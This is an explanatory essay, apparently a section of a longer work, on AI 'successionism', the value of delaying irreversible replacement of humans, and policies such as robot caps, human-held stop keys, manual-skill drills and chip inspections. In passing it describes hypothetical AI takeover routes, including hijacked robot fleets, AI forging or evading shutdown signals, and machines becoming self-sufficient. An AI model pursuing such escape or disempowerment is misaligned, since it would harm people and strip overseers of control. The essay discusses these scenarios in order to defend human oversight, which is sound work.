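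In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew a list of indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and checked AI systems against it. One indicator was a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so someone who thinks consciousness needs a living body would have no reason to accept it.

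Asking the machines whether they have feelings would not help much. A model trained on human writing has learned how people describe pain and joy, so it could produce the same descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its developers could also train it to deny having feelings.

Even conscious machines might not be welcome successors, since they could be miserable. Alexander would also want them to be distinct individuals, and to have art and curiosity. He worries that music may be an accident of how human brains work, and that an AI built for a single goal would lack it. Losing music would be sad, but much less serious than a future without any conscious experience, because machines could presumably live good lives without music.

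Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. Torres says that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successors still want "posthumans" to take over, as long as they are transformed humans. Alexander doubts that merging would keep people competitive. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He also notes that nobody has swords surgically implanted in their arms, but this is less convincing because plenty of people have pacemakers. People might still merge with machines to live longer, even if it didn't keep them competitive.

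### What people alive today are owed

Suppose an alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than people, and they have hopes of their own. Alexander expects that even Page would want humanity to defend itself. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than which species is superior, and that aliens who would commit such a crime are less superior than they think.

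A successionist could reply that some beings matter more than others. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether machines could deserve priority over people, as people do over frogs. If only pleasure and pain count, a machine that could feel far more happiness than any human might have a much stronger claim to resources. But most people do not think that happier humans may kill sadder ones and take their houses, which gives them a reason to think that machines may not do this to humans either, however happy the machines would be.

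Winning a competition does not show that the winner deserved to win. Cane toads spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the predators that tried to eat them, but this shows only that the toads are toxic and breed quickly. Likewise, Sutton's claim that intelligent beings gain power is a prediction about who will be in charge, not about whether they will be good at it. In their interview, Patel made the related objection that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human.

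Sutton answered that most people already have little control over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he thinks the present world is pretty bad. That is a fair reason to be open to change, but not to every change. Patel pointed out that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned to do.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects the claim of inevitability, calling it "a choice masquerading as fate" in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*. In his Keep the Future Human summary, he notes that governments already limit nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These limits have held unevenly, and none of those technologies promised to make its owners as rich as AI might. But they show that a technology can be possible and useful to somebody without everyone pursuing it.

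### What waiting is worth

Someone who cannot decide between these views still has a reason to keep the choice open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about whether to develop wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, whereas people who wait can still build later and may learn something that changes their decision. Waiting is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. Economists call this extra worth option value.

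Suppose that permanently replacing people has a 60 percent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −100, depending, say, on whether the machines turn out to be conscious. Acting now is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

That beats never acting, which is worth 0. But suppose that waiting costs 5 and reveals the answer. People would then go ahead only if the answer was good:

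0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 40 but causes a loss of 5, so it is worth 35 more than acting now. If waiting caused a loss of more than 40, acting now would be better.

Waiting has an advantage because replacement is permanent. If people could undo a bad replacement with a total loss of 10, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10, or 56. They could try it and see what happens instead of waiting.

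| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 20 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result at a total cost of 10 | 56 |
| Wait and learn the answer | 55 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80 percent of the time | 35 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 15 |
| Wait, but a careless rival acts first | −25 |

Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it, and some of the uncertainty may never go away. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel argues that human ideas of good and bad will stop applying as civilisations become less human. He doubts, for example, that murder means anything to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. If he is right, no amount of research could settle whether such a future was worth having, though people could still find out whether the machines were honest and kept their agreements.

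Waiting for a test can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. In the table's example, the test that is right 80 percent of the time would approve 48 of every 60 good successors and 8 of every 40 bad ones, so waiting for it would be worth 48 − 8 − 5, or 35. Waiting would be better than acting now as long as the test was right more than 65 percent of the time.

Delay can also fail because nobody can keep it up. In the last row, the danger is that a careless rival goes ahead with only a 40 percent chance of a good result. Waiting is then better than acting now only if the delay has more than about a 56 percent chance of lasting until the answer is known.

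All these values are invented, and someone who thinks −100 understates how bad human extinction would be would have a stronger case for waiting. Aguirre reaches much the same conclusion without arithmetic. He writes that if people decline to build successors now, they can still decide to go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

### What delay costs for good

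Delaying superintelligence also does irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to be able to cure disease and ageing.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence therefore raises average life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

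(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Even with a 96 percent chance that everyone died at once, the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that bet, and Bostrom does not recommend it. The model is limited to average length of life and a choice between now and never.

His next model lets people wait while research makes AI safer. The best wait is:

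(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the continuous rate at which research lowers it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the model recommends no wait. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
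| 1 percent | none | none | 14 years |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting usually adds too little safety to make up for the deaths in the meantime if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is usually to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn most from testing the actual system. In one of these models, people launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it fails. That pause is valuable for the same reason Arrow and Fisher give, which is that people can act on what they learn.

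In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* abhorrent. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, so his analysis gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In the paper's online discussion, someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this view overall, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

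Successionists cannot use Bostrom's argument, because the benefit he counts is long, healthy lives for people who already exist, and those people would lose it if machines replaced them in the fullest sense. The 62 million deaths a year therefore count against delaying medicine, and against delaying replacement only if people can't have the medicine without being replaced. Medicine need not require replacement, since an AI that found a cure for Alzheimer's disease would not also have to run the army.

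Aguirre thinks people can get most of the medical benefits from AI tools that remain under human control. Bostrom could reply that only superintelligence would deliver them in time for people who are already old. Nobody knows who is right, but the answer greatly affects how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom calculates that if deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90 percent within five years, a person would be less likely to die during a 50-year delay than during ten years at today's death rates.

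A delay could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that each new group might put off the decision again. Keeping an option open has no value if nobody ever uses it, so someone who expected this would have less reason to wait.

### Reasons for successionists to wait

Even someone who strongly wants machine successors has reason not to make an irreversible handover soon. In the worked example, acting now is better than waiting only if they are more than 95 percent sure that the successors would be good. At exactly 95 percent, both choices are worth 90.

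The long spans that successionists often have in mind strengthen the case for patience. If a machine civilisation could last a billion years, a century of delay would shorten it by one ten-millionth. Waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worthy successor by more than about one in ten million, as long as the century didn't bring an equally large risk of some other disaster. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, when considering the whole future and not only people alive today.

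Successionists also need machines that can survive, so even a successionist indifferent to human welfare would want people around until the machines were self-sufficient.

Many successionists care whether replacement can be undone. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and Alexander would be most willing to accept successors that did not replace humanity by force. Consent means little unless people can refuse, so anyone who shares this view should oppose both a takeover and a gradual handover that leaves people unable to say no. Succession doesn't require human extinction. In Alexander's hopeful story, machines settle the galaxy while people may stay on Earth, and the machines would lose very little by giving up one planet.

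None of this shows that humans should rule for ever. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* speaks of not supplanting humanity "at least for a while", and a comment on *Alignment and succession* argues for thinking very carefully before making irreversible changes, without ruling out every form of succession. These arguments will not persuade someone who thinks whatever wins must be best, or who is sure any delay would last for ever. But a successionist who wants humanity's successor to be worthy, and admits that the first candidate might not be, has nearly as much reason as Aguirre to want replacement to be reversible.

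## What could keep the change reversible?

To keep replacement reversible, people have to act while they can still undo it. Most proposals address only one or two causes of lock-in, so a country would need several.

| Proposal | Cause of lock-in | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| People keep practising essential jobs | Lost skills and dependence on machines | Airline pilots fly by hand in simulators |
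| Caps on robots, or a human step in making them | Robots multiply until they no longer need people | Singapore limits the number of cars |
| Stop controls that people hold | Machines do harm and nobody can halt them | Dealers can lock tractors remotely |
| Shared ownership or a guaranteed income | Rulers no longer need the public | Alaska pays an oil dividend |
| Keeping advanced AI out of robots | Machines take over physical work | A treaty bans blinding lasers |
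| Agreements with inspections | Rivals keep their robots | Inspectors watched Cold War missile factories |

### Practising without the machines

Autopilots do most of the flying on modern airliners, but American law requires airline pilots to practise flying without them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* section requires each pilot to fly by hand in a full simulator at least once every 24 months. The exercises include slow flight, a departure and arrival on instruments, and flying with unreliable speed readings.

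Practice outside the simulator is voluntary. The American regulator, the FAA, advises in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that every pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying" and that airlines should find chances for pilots to practise on ordinary flights. The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about such practice with passengers aboard. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes some airlines that require full automation except at take-off and landing, and others that encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

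The FAA also cites a NASA study that found that thinking skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, fade quickly without practice. Drills in other industries should therefore cover diagnosing failures as well as manual work. People would need this diagnostic skill most in a crisis. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that autonomous systems are typically built for uncertainty that statistics can describe, whereas power grids and hospitals also face surprises nobody modelled.

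*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going when AI fails. They would also keep copies of vital records where no AI agent could alter them. A written plan would not be enough if a company had let the old way of working disappear. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a manual fallback "fictional" in that case.

The number of people who stay in practice determines how quickly a country could go back to human workers. Suppose it needs 100,000 electricians to run its grid by hand, and each can train one apprentice in four years, as in the earlier example. If nobody retired, a reserve of 50,000 would restore the full workforce in four years, a reserve of 25,000 in eight, and a reserve of 12,500 in twelve.

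Practice costs money, and an out-of-practice surgeon who did worse than the robot could hurt patients. Simulators remove much of the danger. The cost is easier to bear when every competitor has to pay it, as American airlines do. But the pilots' rule only keeps people skilled at a job they already have. An electricity company that no longer employed electricians would have to pay people for skills it hoped never to use. Governments already do this with army reserves, but no country does it for a whole economy.

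### Capping robots and robot factories

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, propose a cap on robots in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States, China and other countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let robot production grow at most fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of 80 million American robots in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 that companies pay for each permit.

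Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, about as fast as robots multiply in the early years of Binder's model. The cap would therefore do little to slow the boom he expects, although it would prevent a faster one. A country that wanted decades to adjust would need a much lower limit. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Binder, his estimate of roughly annual doubling already allows for heavy regulation, so ordinary safety rules and building permits probably would not be enough.

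The permit price might do more than the cap to protect jobs. If a robot worked 16 hours a day for three years and its permit expired with it, the permit would add:

$200,000 ÷ (16 × 365 × 3) = about $11.40 an hour

In the earlier example, a robot costs about $2.90 an hour, which limits what a person can earn for the same work. The permit would raise that limit to about $14.30 an hour.

Singapore has limited its cars in a similar way since 1990 by auctioning permits, which have sometimes cost more than 100,000 Singapore dollars. But a car is easier to define than a robot, and cars are driven on public roads. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects disputes over what counts as a robot, and over whether to set national limits by population or by the number of robots each country already has. It also suggests that 2032 may be too late, because it expects a large shock to employment in about 2031.

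Another approach is to reserve one step in production for people. Dercuano's *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a set of personal notes, suggests that a person could install a final fuse in each robot. At six minutes per robot, one full-time worker could activate about 20,000 a year, and 50 workers could activate a million. These workers could refuse to activate more robots, but so small a group would be easy to replace or threaten. Robots that could build the rest of the machine could probably also learn to fit the fuse. The rule would therefore work only if inspectors enforced it, or if the robot needed something that other machines could not make.

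### Who holds the off switch?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that robots should stop working unless people regularly renew their permission to run. For example, an office run by people could use a secret digital key to sign a message allowing a robot to run until Friday. A chip in the robot would check the signature and stop the robot safely if no new message arrived. An AI could not forge the signature without the key, and jamming the signal would stop the robot instead of freeing it.

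Gruetzemacher also wants power stations to have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass, with two people required to approve a restart. American nuclear weapons already require codes before use. Ordinary machines can also be locked remotely, as Russian troops found in 2022 after taking farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine.

A remote lock gives great power to whoever controls it. A government could shut down the hospital robots in a rebellious city, and an enemy who stole the key could stop a whole country's machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that attackers could disable driverless cars to block roads, or hijack vehicles to attack ports. A national stop system would give such attackers another target.

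Dividing the key would reduce this danger. If robots needed signatures from any three of five independent offices to keep running, two hostile offices could not stop them, because the other three could still renew permission. Two corrupt offices could not keep dangerous robots running without a third signature. A country could also use separate keys for each region and give medical robots longer permission, so that one mistake would not stop everything. None of this helps if one ruler controls all five offices, or if a factory secretly leaves out the chip.

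Officials also have to be willing to use the switch. Gruetzemacher recommends securing food, medicine and backup power first, since leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can survive. He considers this politically easier than slowing AI down. Yet he reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so these preparations may be harder to arrange than he thinks.

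### Would income preserve influence?

In Plan A, Americans receive a Citizen's Dividend of $45,000 in 2032. Paying it to all 340 million would cost about $15 trillion, roughly half of what the American economy now produces in a year. This is affordable in the scenario because output nearly doubles every year. But only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so hardly anyone could pressure the government by going on strike.

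A guaranteed income would prevent poverty but would not by itself preserve people's influence. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans had a say in what happened next because they could vote, and the dividend gave them no extra power to defend it.

Shares in the machines might be safer for citizens than a government payment, because a government that wanted to take the shares away would have to seize property from millions of owners and fight them in court. But small shareholders often leave voting to fund managers, so wide ownership could still leave control with a few people. Citizens would keep more influence if their shares came with votes and nobody could buy up the shares.

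Kulveit and colleagues suggest using taxes on AI to subsidise human participation in important industries, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates to argue for each person's interests. The subsidies and democratic reforms look more promising than the delegates, because delegates would make people depend on AI to defend them from AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

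### Keeping advanced AI out of robots

Christopher Butler (2025), in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, calls for a treaty that would keep AI out of robot bodies, aircraft, ships, road vehicles, power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. If every country obeyed, AI would still need people for physical work, so people could stop it by going on strike.

Countries can agree to ban a technology before it is widely used, as they did with blinding laser weapons in 1995. However, nobody expected those lasers to transform the economy. If robots could make a country ten times as productive, a country that banned them would give up nine-tenths of what it could have produced.

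Some of that loss would be in lives. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so driverless cars that halved the number would save 20,000 lives a year. Butler accepts that today's self-driving cars may seem safer than human drivers, but he fears that a superintelligence could turn a whole fleet against people. Sexton (2025) argues in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that robots could help with American shortages in health care, housing and transport. The loss in care would be small at first, since robots cannot yet do most nursing, but it would grow as they improved and populations aged.

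A ban on robot bodies would also leave AI free to influence elections, manage companies and direct human workers through earpieces. Butler could reply that the workers could still take the earpieces out. Being able to do so would protect people from extinction by self-sufficient machines much better than from losing political influence.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend building specialised robots, setting security standards, and banning only the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They worry most about AGI in robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and carry powerful computers, because a software update could turn millions of household robots into attackers. A specialised robot, such as one that washes dishes and cannot leave the kitchen, is much less dangerous.

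This looks better than Butler's treaty because it would allow factory arms and perhaps driverless cars. Vermeer and colleagues still warn that nearly all restrictions, and perhaps all of them, would harm economic competitiveness. Specialised machines might also stop depending on people, because a large enough collection of them could do all the essential jobs. Governments would therefore still have to watch the whole system.

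### What robot laws cover in late 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is mainly about preventing accidents. It requires makers to protect control systems from tampering and sets rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines, including stopping them remotely. A factory with no employees could meet all of these requirements.

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in or stop high-risk AI systems, which can include AI that controls a robot's safety functions. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act says only that developers "may" use backup systems. The Act does not require a hospital or a power company to be able to work without AI.

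China's industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots in early 2026, covering parts, complete machines, uses, safety and ethics. Standards like these can make robots safer, but they could also speed up the replacement of humans, because factories can make standard parts more cheaply.

The United States relies mostly on general laws on workplace safety and defective products to govern robots. *The Law of Stop* describes Bill 9917, which would have the government consider requiring operators to switch to a backup or an earlier version when an AI system fails. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether robot imports threaten national security, which concerns who makes the robots.

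A few measures do address replacement, but they only collect data on it. Since 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the federal government about job losses caused by AI.

In 2016, the European Parliament considered going further. A draft would have made companies declare how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should robot workers be considered 'electronic persons'?*. The draft also proposed registering robots with the authorities (CNN, 2016). A German engineering association objected that the rules would be bureaucratic and hold back development. The Parliament's final resolution, in 2017, called for common rules on robots but rejected a robot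 tax.

None of the EU, Chinese or American measures described here limits how many people robots may replace, or requires a country to keep enough skilled people to reverse the change.

### What inspectors could check

Factories, chips and power plants are much harder to hide than software, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can spot a new factory, but inspectors would have to go inside to see whether people or robots worked there.

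Chips are the best place to start, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. Other auditors would track new chips from the factories. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The United States could then be confident of accounting for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

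The missing 1.5 percent could still matter. Plan A imagines the United States alone having the computing power of five billion Nvidia H100 chips in 2032, and 1.5 percent of that would equal 75 million H100s. The gap would be much smaller if auditors had tracked every new chip from the start, because then only older chips could be missing.

The problem of tracking robots resembles one that Cold War inspectors solved for missiles. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Robots would be harder to track than missiles, since many more companies can make them and a car factory could switch to producing them.

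Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure, while the United States has trouble directing companies quickly. Plan A needs both countries to do both things well. Secrecy need not rule out inspection, since the Soviet Union was at least as secretive as China and still accepted inspectors at Votkinsk. But the Soviet Union only had to open one gate so that large missiles could be counted, whereas Plan A would open much of a country's most valuable industry.

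Inspectors can only report cheating, so an agreement also needs a way to deter it. Plan A relies partly on each side being able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed, which *A short summary of AI 2040* calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It also provides for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves, though *Plan A by AI 2040* questions how reliable those provisions would be. They would also be of little use once hospitals and farms depended on the robots, so an agreement would have to preserve human skills too.

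Plan A treats reversibility as temporary. Its long-term aim is to hand control to AI systems that people trust, probably in 2040.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and it does not mention robots. If the tools worked, they could delay AI capable of running robot factories, which would give people more time to prepare.

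According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In an early tally, signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, so they do not speak for the whole industry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger and doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

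### Warning signs

Governments could measure whether people were losing the ability to reverse the change. Most of the data would come from records that companies and governments already keep, but drills and tests of stop controls would be new.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per robot built | Add up the hours worked from the mine to the finished robot | They fall towards zero |
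| Share of essential services that people can run | Hold regular drills without AI | More services fail, or the drills stop |
| New workers for each one who retires from an essential trade | Use training and pension records | The ratio stays below one |
| Share of robots that people can stop | Test a random sample | It falls |
| Share of tax that comes from people's earnings | Use government accounts | It falls for years |
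| Money that AI systems spend without human approval | Audit companies | It grows faster than the economy |

Kulveit and colleagues propose the last measure, along with tracking how complex laws become, since people cannot easily challenge laws they do not understand.

The number of hours people work to make each robot would show how close machines were to making more of themselves without people. Suppose a robot costs $24,000 and 60 percent of that is labour at $30 an hour. Making it would then take about 480 hours of human work. If that fell to one hour, 500 full-time workers could supply all the human labour for a million robots a year.

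Machines might still depend on people even if the average were low, because the remaining hour could be a repair that no robot could do. Inspectors would need to know which jobs still required people, as well as how long those jobs took. The drills would test more directly whether people could manage without the machines. A government could make each new robot permit depend on passing them, so that a city that could not run its water supply by hand for a week could not automate any more of it.
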